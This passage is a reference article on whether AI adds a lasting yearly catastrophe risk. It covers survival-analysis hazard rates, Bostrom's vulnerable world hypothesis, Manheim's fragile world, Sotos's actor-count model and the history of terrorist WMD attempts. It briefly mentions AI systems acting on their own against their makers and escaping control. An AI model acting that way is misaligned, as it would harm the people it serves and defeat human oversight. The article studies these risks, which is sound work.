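# Persistent AI risk: proliferation, the offense-defense balance and whether the yearly danger can fall to near zero

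## What would it mean for AI risk to fall to near zero?

Persistent AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence exposes the world to some chance of catastrophe every year, indefinitely. A more familiar view is that humanity builds very capable AI systems once, handles that step well or badly, and lives with the result. On either view, the harm could come from people who use AI to attack others, people who cause a disaster through carelessness, or AI systems that act on their own against their makers' intentions. In *Existential Risks*, an early survey of threats to humanity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) listed dangers similar to all three: a terrorist who engineers a doomsday virus, an accident with self-replicating machines, and a superintelligence whose programmers mistakenly give it a destructive goal.

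When a danger recurs every year, harm can seem very unlikely in any one year and still be close to certain over a long enough period. So the claim that AI risk will "fall to near zero" needs to specify which events count, what period it covers, and how fast the yearly chance has to shrink.

### Recoverable and existential catastrophes

From here on, "catastrophe" means an event that does grave damage on a global scale: one that kills at least tens of millions of people or causes a comparable breakdown of the institutions that keep societies running. The threshold is a convention, and writers set it in different places. Bostrom's later work on vulnerable technologies, for example, uses a threshold he calls civilizational devastation.

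The more important distinction is between catastrophes from which humanity recovers and those from which it does not, which Bostrom (2002) called "endurable" and "terminal". He classed the world wars, the influenza epidemics and the Black Death as endurable because none of them determined humanity's long-term fate. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) gives the usual definition of an existential catastrophe, in which intelligent life that began on Earth either dies out prematurely or permanently loses most of its potential for desirable development. A global tyranny that never ends would qualify without any extinction, while a war that kills most people alive might not. Bostrom borrows a comparison from Derek Parfit between peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is far larger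 than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because only the war that kills everyone erases all later history.

The term "existential catastrophe" is widely used, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that it is "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to. One open question is whether to measure the loss in expected value or in potential, which can give different results.

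A recoverable catastrophe can happen again, but an existential one can happen at most once, which matters for the mathematics. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterward, and this is Bostrom's main reason for thinking that trial and error, which is how societies have handled most dangers, fails for existential risks. The formulas below apply to both kinds, but "survival" means that humanity still has a future in the existential case, and only that the first catastrophe has not yet happened in the recoverable case.

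### The hazard rate and the survival formula

The hazard rate is roughly the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year, given that none has happened before. The concept belongs to survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), for instance, applies it to falls. Strictly, the hazard is a rate per unit of time, not a probability, but the two are nearly equal when small. A rate of 1% a year gives a 0.995% chance within the year.

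To survive several years in a row, the world has to survive each of them, so the chances multiply. If the hazards in successive years are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance of getting through n years is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

When h is small, 1 − h is almost exactly e^(−h), where e is the constant 2.718… that governs continuous growth and decay. Multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents, so the whole product collapses to e^(−X), where X is the sum of the hazards. If the hazard varies continuously, X is the area under its curve:

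X = ∫ h(t) dt, and the chance of survival = e^(−X).

The probability of survival is about 90% if X is 0.1, 37% if X is 1, and below 1% if X is 5. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X) with the sum taken over all future time. This chance is above zero if the sum is finite, but if the sum grows without bound, it falls to zero and catastrophe is certain sooner or later. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) build their analysis in *Existential Risk and Growth* on this condition. They call X itself "cumulative risk". Below, the term has its more everyday meaning, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point within a stated period, or ever, which is 1 − e^(−X).

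If catastrophes are recoverable and leave the hazard unchanged, X is also the average number of catastrophes in the period. A hazard of 0.1% a year means one catastrophe per thousand years on average, though a given millennium may have none or several.

### Three paths for the hazard

The hazard rates in these three cases are illustrations, not estimates, and the arithmetic is this reference's own.

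If the hazard stays at 0.1% a year, X, the sum of the yearly hazards, is 0.1 after a century and the cumulative risk is about 9.5%. After a thousand years X is 1 and the risk is 63%. X grows without limit, so the chance of lasting forever is zero.

If the hazard instead starts ten times higher, at 1% a year, and halves every 20 years, the area under the curve is 0.01 × 20 / ln 2, or about 0.289, and the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 25%. Nearly all of that risk falls in the first century. If no catastrophe happens by then, the chance of one ever happening after that is less than 1%.

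Finally, the hazard could follow 0.01/(1 + t/10), with t in years. It also starts at 1%, drops to 0.5% after ten years and 0.09% after a hundred, and keeps falling toward zero. But its sum up to year t is 0.1 × ln(1 + t/10), which grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

| Hazard path | Risk within 100 years | Risk within 1,000 years | Risk ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% a year | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
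| 1%, halving every 20 years | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.01/(1 + t/10) | 21% | 37% | 100% |

The ranking depends on how far ahead one looks. Over a century, the constant hazard is the safest of the three and the halving hazard is the most dangerous, even though it is the only one that leaves any chance of never having a catastrophe. Under the slowly declining hazard, catastrophe is eventually certain, but its probability takes about 10,000 years to reach 50% and something like 10²¹ years to reach 99%.

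The long-run outcome depends on how fast the hazard falls, not just on whether it falls. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks 2008) examines what it would take for anything, from a computer file to a civilization, to last indefinitely. It shows that a hazard falling in proportion to 1/t^(1+ε) leaves a positive chance of lasting forever for any ε above zero. At exactly 1/t, that chance is zero. In the slowly declining case above, squaring the denominator lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens from 100% to 9.5%.

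Eubanks compares declining hazards by what he calls "years at risk", the number of years at the starting hazard that would carry as much danger as the declining hazard does over an infinite future. For the halving hazard, this is about 29 years.

### Hazard floors

A hazard floor is a level above zero below which the hazard rate never falls. Any floor makes X infinite, because at least that amount is added to the sum every year. If the halving hazard from the earlier example stopped falling at 0.01% a year, it would reach that floor after about 133 years, so for the first century it would be identical to a hazard that keeps halving. Once it reached the floor, each further 10,000 years would bring a 63% chance of catastrophe.

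An example from Eubanks shows how a minimum yearly risk can remain despite a great deal of effort. Someone keeps data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year, adds another such drive every year, and rebuilds any that fail. The data are lost only if every drive fails in the same year, and each added drive halves the chance of that. The data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever if the drives fail independently. But if there is also any constant yearly chance of an event that destroys all the drives together (Eubanks suggests a giant comet), the chance of lasting forever falls to zero. By the same reasoning, adding layers of defense against an AI-enabled attack keeps lowering the hazard only as long as no single flaw defeats all of them at once.

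### Near zero for a century, and without limit

For someone planning over a century, what matters is the total risk over those hundred years, whether the yearly hazard falls, stays flat or fluctuates. Keeping that total under 1% requires an average hazard of no more than about one in 10,000 a year. The hazard can meet this target without ever reaching zero, since a hazard that levelled off at one in 100,000 a year would add only 0.1% per century. For comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the existential hazard from asteroids, supervolcanoes and all other natural causes combined is below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century. The estimate is based on the record of natural catastrophes and the typical survival of mammal species.

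Over an unlimited future, no constant risk counts as near zero, because even a small one makes catastrophe almost certain eventually. Toby Ord compares constant and falling risk in *The Precipice* (2020), in passages reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security*. A constant existential risk of 1% a century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already lasted. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century (to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on), humanity would have about a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord therefore treats risk as a budget for the entire future, to be used slowly because it can't be replenished.

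The limitless horizon is an idealization, though. The same forum post points out that if the death of the last stars will end everything in a trillion years anyway, a constant hazard of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to only about 1%. Over Parfit's billion more years of a habitable Earth, keeping the total risk under 10% requires a hazard of about one in ten billion a year. Natural hazards also keep the yearly risk above zero. Bostrom (2013) holds that existential risk cannot be eliminated entirely, and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, "survival" means avoiding a human-made catastrophe until a natural one occurs. The most anyone can sensibly ask is that AI not add a lasting yearly risk much higher than the natural one.

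### State risk and transition risk

Whether AI adds such a floor depends partly on whether its risk is a state risk or a transition risk, a distinction that the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* credits to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. The entry gives asteroids as an example. Without a way to deflect them, an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029. Transition risk, also called step risk, comes from moving to a new level of technology and ends once the move is complete. It does not generally grow with the time the transition takes.

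In the survival formula, a transition adds to X once, while a state adds a little every year. A transition with a 10% chance of catastrophe adds about 0.105. A state with a hazard of 0.1% a year adds the same amount every 105 years.

A technology can bring both transition risks and state risks. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That risk, real given what was known at the time, was over within moments. The nuclear arsenals that followed are a state risk, which the world still carries. Transitions can also recur. If each new generation of AI systems has its own chance of going wrong, an endless series of transitions adds to X much as a state risk does.

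The forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest case of transition risk. That description fits well when the danger lies in building the first system powerful enough to escape control. It fits less well when the danger lies in what many people can do with such systems afterwards. The argument that this second danger would last uses three terms. Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more actors, whether by open release, theft, copying, independent development or falling cost. An open-weight model is an AI model whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and modify; once copies are in private hands, its developer cannot recall them. The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend, for a stated kind of attack and stated actors. It can favor the defender in one field and the attacker in another, and new technology can shift it. Writing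 about genetic medicine in 2002, Bostrom saw "no guarantee that defense will always keep pace with offense".

### The disputed question

The danger from AI could end after a transition, decline over time, or settle at a level above zero. The hope that it will end resembles the "time of perils" hypothesis about existential risk in general. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad defines this as the view that risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives. He thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported. The danger might decline over time because defenses improve along with attacks, or because richer societies will pay more for safety, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue. On the pessimistic view, the danger persists because the number of people able to cause a catastrophe keeps growing, some of them will always be malicious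 or careless, and no defense is complete.

Someone who thinks it 60% likely that the yearly risk has a floor above zero cannot consistently put the chance of surviving indefinitely above 40%, however well the transition goes.

Even a century without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the yearly risk is near zero. The chance of such a century is 37% if the risk is a steady 1% a year, 90% at 0.1% and 99% at 0.01%, so it would count somewhat against the 1% rate but barely help distinguish between the other two. The evidence has to come from the causes of the risk: who can do the damage, how quickly that group grows, and how well everyone else can protect themselves.

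## Can a technology leave the world permanently vulnerable?

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known argument that a single discovery could expose humanity to lasting danger. The wiki entry *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* traces the worry back to 1945, when Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must destroy itself.

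Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn no black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. He adds that humanity cannot return a ball to the urn, because it cannot un-invent a technology.

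Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on it turned out to be hard to build because it needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to make a bomb with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

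Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could persuade his colleagues to stop publishing only by telling them why. A government could close the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would work out the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. Confiscating the materials would hardly work either, because glass is everywhere. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Even the collapse of society might not end the danger, since survivors would pass the method on, and if they forgot it, someone would rediscover it once physics resumed.

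Nuclear weapons are rare because fissile material is hard to make, not because the energy is expensive. Michael Nielsen calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000, and that a modern American thermonuclear bomb costs only about $8,000 per kiloton. He calls it fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to make fissile material.

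### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless it has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which he takes to describe the present world, has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
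- **Limited global governance.** The world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states see vital security interests at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** People and states act from a wide range of recognizably human motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

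Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. That death toll is more than double the share of the population killed by the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15% or less. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes in policing and government, and a disaster on this scale might be enough.

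The hypothesis is conditional, so it does not imply that civilization is doomed. It says what would happen if the default condition persisted.

### Ease against destructiveness

"Easy nukes" is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that does more harm per use can be harder to use and still create this kind of vulnerability.

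Bostrom shows this with two cases that differ only in the weapon. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. A well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so the case may fall short of a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team spends the year making a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, so one success anywhere is enough. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. He notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

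With a little over eight billion people alive, 15% is about 1.2 billion deaths. Reaching that figure would take around 1,200 attacks that each kill a million people, or twelve that each kill 100 million. The attackers need not know of one another. In "easy nukes", hundreds of people could each bomb a city, even though no one person could plausibly bomb hundreds of them.

This also explains why Bostrom expects little from efforts to make people less destructive. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let an average person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed for devastation could vary by several orders of magnitude. If that number is equally likely to fall anywhere in a thousandfold range (on a logarithmic scale), halving the apocalyptic residual changes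 the outcome in about 10% of cases. For a millionfold range, the figure is about 5%.

That estimate is about whether devastation ever happens, not how soon. When one attacker is enough to cause it and attempts are rare and independent, halving the number of attackers does halve the hazard rate. But if the technology stays available forever, this only delays devastation.

Bostrom's other types don't require an apocalyptic residual. In Type-2a ("safe first strike"), powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so, as rival nuclear states would if whoever struck first escaped retaliation. He suggests that a race to build superintelligent machines could be a real case, if the leading developer had to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. In Type-2b ("worse global warming"), a great many people each do slight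 damage, and the total is devastating. Type-0 ("surprising strangelets") covers technologies with a hidden flaw that causes disaster by accident, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into another form of matter. Type-0 is largely a transition risk, because the discovery leads to disaster by default, while Type-1 is more naturally a state risk, which lasts as long as people can use the weapon.

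### How vulnerabilities open and close

However, a vulnerability can be temporary. In "easy nukes", it begins when someone discovers the simple method. Bostrom says it can end in two ways: technology may advance until people can afford to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or it may regress until nobody can produce them. Even then, the vulnerability may remain, since existing bombs could outlast the ability to build new ones. If protection is impossible, which Bostrom thinks may be true of nuclear weapons, and technology does not regress, the world becomes "permanently vulnerable".

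This is how a single invention can turn into a hazard floor. Suppose a new weapon brings a 1% yearly chance of devastation. If an affordable defense arrives after 20 years, the yearly hazards sum to 0.2 and the total risk from that weapon is about 18%. If none ever arrives, the risk reaches 63% within a century and keeps rising toward certainty. For the same yearly danger, the total risk depends on when the vulnerability closes, if it ever does.

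The timing of defenses therefore matters even if someone will eventually invent every dangerous technology. Bostrom favors "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He points out that even a month's delay could be important if a technology brings significant risk every month until defenses are ready. But he concedes that this alone cannot handle cases where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where destruction keeps the advantage even at "technological maturity", the point at which humanity has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that is feasible. In those cases, waiting might never bring an adequate defense.

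The world can be stabilized even if the vulnerability stays open. People could still build the weapon, but far stronger policing or global governance would keep them from using it. That could push the yearly hazard very low, though only for as long as the controls worked.

The vulnerable world hypothesis and the claim that risk persists could also each be true without the other. A severe vulnerability that closed after five years would fit the hypothesis, but a world that survived those years would face no lasting hazard from it. A weapon with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing devastation, and no possible defense, would probably leave the next century intact. Few people would call devastation "extremely likely" in that case, and in Bostrom's own example of bio-doom it comes within a few years. Yet the yearly risk could never fall below 0.1% while that weapon existed. Even strong evidence against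 the hypothesis therefore would not show that the yearly danger falls to near zero.

### Inventions that neutralize earlier ones

The simplest version of the urn leaves out the possibility that one invention makes another less dangerous. Bostrom acknowledges that differential development makes little sense if each ball's color comes as a complete surprise. He suggests imagining balls with textures that hint at their color, or elastic bands that join some of them.

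*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay written for a contest inviting criticism of effective altruism, takes this much further. Its central idea is that a ball can change color, meaning that other inventions can make a dangerous technology safe. Cheap and effective vaccines, better protective equipment or engineered immune systems could each counter bioterrorism. Sturdier buildings, or vehicles that let people live far apart, might make nuclear weapons survivable even if they were easy to build. On this view progress should be broad and fast, because the more technologies people develop at once, the likelier it is that a defense arrives before the danger or together with it. If the defense comes later, faster progress shortens the wait.

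Faster invention can reduce the total risk by shortening the period of vulnerability. If a defense requires 40 more inventions and the world makes two of them a year, the vulnerability lasts 20 years. At four a year, it lasts ten, and the accumulated hazard halves. This assumes that faster progress does not raise the yearly hazard, for instance by giving more people access to the weapon. It also assumes that people can build and distribute defenses as quickly as they invent them, which is doubtful for anything that has to reach billions of people.

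The larger difficulty is that the essay assumes technological maturity is stable, which implies that every dangerous technology has some future technology that disarms it. Whether this is true is the point in dispute. The essay offers some support by suggesting that black balls are extremely rare, at most about one in 500 million, so there could easily be a counter for each. But a large supply of harmless inventions does not show that any of them counters a particular weapon, or does so at a price the world can pay.

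Nielsen gives a better reason to take antidotes seriously. He argues that a technology's destructive power depends on the technologies and institutions around it. Fire is much less dangerous where there are fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and building laws. Whether a pathogen causes a pandemic likewise depends on whether existing immune systems can fight it off. If Nielsen is right, the urn metaphor is misleading because it gives each technology a fixed color. But a change in the surroundings could also make a familiar technology more dangerous.

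### Is there a trend?

Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He sees a continuum of positions between the two and doubts that anyone can test them in the usual way, because they concern all possible future technologies and combinations of those technologies.

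The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in November 2018, when the paper was still a draft, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias. Hanson accepts that Bostrom does not claim the world is already vulnerable. But he is skeptical of a broader belief, common among people in technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes. He says he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for any of these harms.

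Hanson later added two remarks in support. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

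This is a good objection to the claim that the world is steadily moving toward "easy nukes", because anyone who claims a trend should be able to show it, and fears about ever more powerful individuals predate the evidence for them. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis itself, which requires only that a dangerous capability appear at some point, perhaps suddenly. Sandberg's comparison also counts the cost of building a weapon, which thieves do not pay, as a reader commented under Hanson's post.

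An example in Nielsen's notes shows how little a flat record may reveal. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in inert oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have essentially never seen one. But once they understand enough chemistry, they could ignite the sand with a little oxygen and an intense spark, and the burning magnesium would break down the carbon dioxide, releasing more oxygen to feed the fire. A historian there would find no upward trend in fire damage before the sand was lit. Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry, but the logic does not depend on magnesium. He also recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander with long experience of naval weapons, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

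Hanson also worries that unlikely but extreme scenarios are a poor guide to how much governance the world needs, much as lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law", because one can also imagine extreme scenarios in which strong governance causes the harm. Bostrom says almost nothing about the possible downsides of stronger governance because he considers them already well known, and Hanson thinks Bostrom should look for new downsides as carefully as he looks for new benefits. Bostrom does say that he offers no overall verdict. But the objection is especially strong for a permanent vulnerability, because the controls would also have to be permanent, and any yearly chance that they fail or become oppressive would accumulate in the same way as the danger they hold back.

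### Fragility without a black ball

David Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that the world could become vulnerable without anyone drawing a black ball. He replaces the urn with a robot exploring a landscape for rewards. In this picture, Bostrom's concern is that the robot might step into a trap. Manheim adds that its digging might undermine the ground, so that white and gray balls together cause a collapse that none of them would cause alone. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock sufficient for complete collapse approaches certainty.

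A technology can make the world more vulnerable by increasing the number of things people depend on. If a system needs all its parts and they fail independently, their chances of failure combine as yearly hazards do, so a system with a hundred parts, each with a 0.1% chance of failing, has a 9.5% chance of failing. An old family farm relied on the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbors. A modern farm relies on satellites, computer chips, remote servers and the companies that run them, and the same outage can hit many farms at once. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their different suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down.

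Manheim thinks markets will not correct this. A firm can lose no more than its own existence, so it spends too little on preventing failures that would also ruin others. Moderate spending on safety may make things worse, because failures become rare enough for people to build much larger and more entangled systems before the next failure. By then they may have lost the equipment and skills to go back to simpler systems.

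A hazard of this kind would be harder to eliminate than "easy nukes" because it involves no attacker for the police to intercept and no single weapon to defend against, and it would grow over time. Manheim's main remedy is to invest in technologies that make systems more resilient, though he thinks effective global governance and restrictions on technological development could plausibly help too.

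Manheim acknowledges that his argument fails if new technologies come to favor robustness over efficiency in every critical system, if society becomes rich enough to afford ample backups, or if engineers get good at spotting weaknesses in advance. Deliberate design has already made computer networks resilient, at least against the faults designers expect. He also says that the risk is probably not yet critical, and businesses recovered from the real disruptions he cites, such as the paint shortage or an outage at the software company Salesforce that interrupted sales work across many industries. These cases support his claim that hidden dependencies are common, but they do little to establish that complete collapse becomes inevitable, which also requires failures to spread or coincide on a far larger scale.

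The more modest claim still matters for Bostrom's argument, because the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization depends on their targets as well as their weapons. If food, power and communications come to rely on a few shared systems, attacks that an earlier society would have withstood could devastate civilization, so a Type-1 vulnerability could arise without any new weapon.

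## How does the number of capable actors become a yearly risk?

The apocalyptic residual is dangerous only if its members can get a weapon that works. The yearly danger depends on how many people or organizations could cause a catastrophe, how often one of them attempts it or sets it off by accident, and how often existing defenses fail. As a first approximation,

hazard rate ≈ N × a × s.

Here N is the number of capable actors, a is each actor's yearly chance of attempting a catastrophe or accidentally triggering one, and s is the chance that the attempt or accident gets past the defenses of the time.

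Suppose the world has 100,000 capable actors, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to cause a catastrophe in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. On average, there would be an attempt every ten years and a catastrophe every hundred, so the yearly risk would be about 1%. This danger would be hard to notice by looking at individuals, because each actor would have only a one in 20,000 chance of ever trying over a 50-year career.

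Like any hazard rate, the product N × a × s is close to the yearly probability only while it is small. If the actors are independent, the exact probability of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − a × s)^N. With ten million actors in the example, the product is 1 but the probability is 63%.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses a closely related formula for catastrophic terrorism, in which expected harm equals the attempt rate times the success rate times severity. Its attempt rate corresponds to N × a. For the hazard rate, severity matters only for whether an attack counts as a catastrophe, so it is part of s. An attack that goes as planned and kills a thousand people therefore counts as a failure, because it is below the threshold for a catastrophe.

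### A race between actors and defenses

If N doubles every two years and nothing else changes, the hazard doubles too, and the example world reaches a 50% chance of catastrophe in just over nine years. Holding the hazard at 1% requires the success rate to halve every two years, from one in ten to one in 320 after a decade and about one in 10,000 after two decades. Catastrophe is still eventually certain under any constant hazard, including 1%.

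The table shows how much depends on small differences in pace. In every row, the hazard starts at 1% and the number of capable actors doubles every two years.

| Success rate halves every | Hazard rate | Risk within 25 years | Risk ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | halves every 10 years | 11% | 13% |
| 24 months | stays at 1% | 22% | 100% |
| 30 months | doubles every 10 years | 49% | 100% |
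| never | doubles every 2 years | over 99.9% | 100% |

More generally, if N grows at a continuous yearly rate g and s falls at a rate d, the total hazard over all future time is h₀/(d − g) when d is larger than g, where h₀ is the starting hazard. Otherwise the total is infinite. Defenders therefore need to keep d above g, and a gap that shrinks toward zero may not be enough. If d − g shrinks as c/t, the hazard falls as 1/t^c, and the total is finite only if c is above 1, which is the boundary Eubanks found for declining hazards.

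A one-time improvement in defense lowers the hazard only temporarily if the number of capable actors, N, keeps growing. If a new safeguard cuts the success rate tenfold but N doubles every two years, the hazard returns to its original level in under seven years.

The number of human actors can't double forever. Starting from 100,000, it would reach the whole world population after about 33 years. After that, any steady fall in the success rate would reduce the hazard, provided the world had survived that long. The number of AI systems isn't capped by population, since people can run as many copies as their computers allow.

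Doubling every two years is an assumption, and the number of capable actors, N, may grow in jumps. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British defense think tank, describes how open-weight models put near-frontier capabilities beyond any developer's control. A single release could therefore add many actors at once.

### Sotos's model of civilizational lifetimes

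The physician John Sotos used a model of this kind to estimate how long a civilization lasts once many individuals have the power to end it. In Sotos (2018), *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the chance that a civilization survives y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y).

E is the number of people, coalitions or states that control a means of ending civilization, and P is the yearly chance that each of them triggers it, for reasons that range from hatred to ineptitude. Civilization ends the first time anyone triggers one. Sotos treats defenses as lowering E, so E × P corresponds to N × a × s.

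The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years, where E is the number of capable actors and P is each one's yearly chance of acting. Sotos puts E at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia, so a median of 1,000 years requires P to be no more than 0.035%. If a million people had the means and each had a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of using them, the median would be about 700 years.

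Growth in E shortens these times a great deal. What matters is the total exposure, counted in actor-years: ten actors for one year bring as much danger as one actor for ten years. If E grows at a yearly rate r, exposure builds up faster and faster, and a median of M years under constant E becomes

ln(1 + r × M) / r.

If the number of actors grows by 1% a year, the median falls from 600 years to about 190, by which time there are only about seven times as many actors as at the start. The median would be about 130 years with 2% growth, and about 15 years if the number of actors doubled every two years.

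To gauge how large E could become, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for publications on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, almost 180,000 of them on five or more publications. He suggests that a few innovations could raise E to 10,000. If P were then one in ten million, civilization would have a 1% chance of ending within about ten years.

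These figures show how quickly small probabilities add up, but they are not a forecast. Sotos uses the authors as a stand-in for people who could exploit a technique that nobody has yet described, assumes the values of P without measuring them, and assumes that every use of the weapon ends civilization. Sotos cites an earlier model by Cooper (2013), in which ten billion people each have a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing an agent that kills half the population. Humanity lasts 8,000 years on average in that model, even though its numbers imply about a thousand releases in the first year. The population presumably collapses early and then survives at a size that produces few attackers, so the 8,000-year average is a poor guide to how long civilization would last.

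One objection to Sotos is that E cannot stay above zero for long, because people will develop a defense. He replies that a new danger can follow each one that is countered. If biology allows a million different attacks and each takes a year to counter, the world stays vulnerable for a million years even though every defense works. A defense also has to reach people in time, and governments have to decide to use it. A series of temporary vulnerabilities could therefore create a hazard floor, though the figure of a million attacks is hypothetical.

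### How often has anyone tried?

The chance that a capable person attempts a catastrophe is the hardest part of the model to measure, because most people known to have wanted one lacked the means. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, recounts that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin between 1990 and 1995 but failed to acquire biological agents. Its leader hoped to start a war between the United States and Japan and topple the Japanese government. The cult attacked the Tokyo subway with hastily made sarin, killing about a dozen people.

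Al-Qaeda had begun an ambitious effort to develop such weapons before the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, and terrorists kept trying afterward, according to The National Interest's *Low-Tech Terrorism*. But the Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) recounts that militants in the years after 9/11 only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality. Aum and al-Qaeda had the motive but lacked the capability, so the model does not count them in N. Their failures are reassuring only as long as such groups cannot acquire that capability.

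Conventional attacks on the scale of 9/11 have been rare too. RUSI's *25 Years After 9/11: Whatever Happened to Mass-Effect Terrorism?* (September 2026) calls it a mystery that no comparable attack has followed, and warns against complacency given new motivations, better means of delivery and weapons devised with AI. Haass's *Postwar retreat* (2026) gives much of the credit to governments that made it harder for terrorists to emerge and succeed. Interaksyon's *The failure to stop 9/11 was a catastrophe* (2026) says police now stop the vast majority of plots at the planning stage, although people who act alone remain a constant threat.

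Terrorists may also prefer simpler weapons. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* points out that failure can expose a network, alienate its supporters and bring state retaliation, so groups choose methods that are cheap and reliable. Guns and vehicles work, while a chemical or biological attack is "extremely hard to undertake", according to RUSI's *25 Years After 9/11. The Next Global Shock Could be Infinitely Worse*.

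The restraint that skilled people have shown so far is weaker evidence than it looks. If all of Sotos's 180,000 frequent authors had been able to cause a catastrophe for the past 25 years (4.5 million person-years), a rate of one attempt per million person-years would have led to four or five attempts. None has come to light, but these people never had that ability, so the record can't show how they would use it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem" and argues that it makes catastrophic AI risks harder to estimate.

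### What the simple model leaves out

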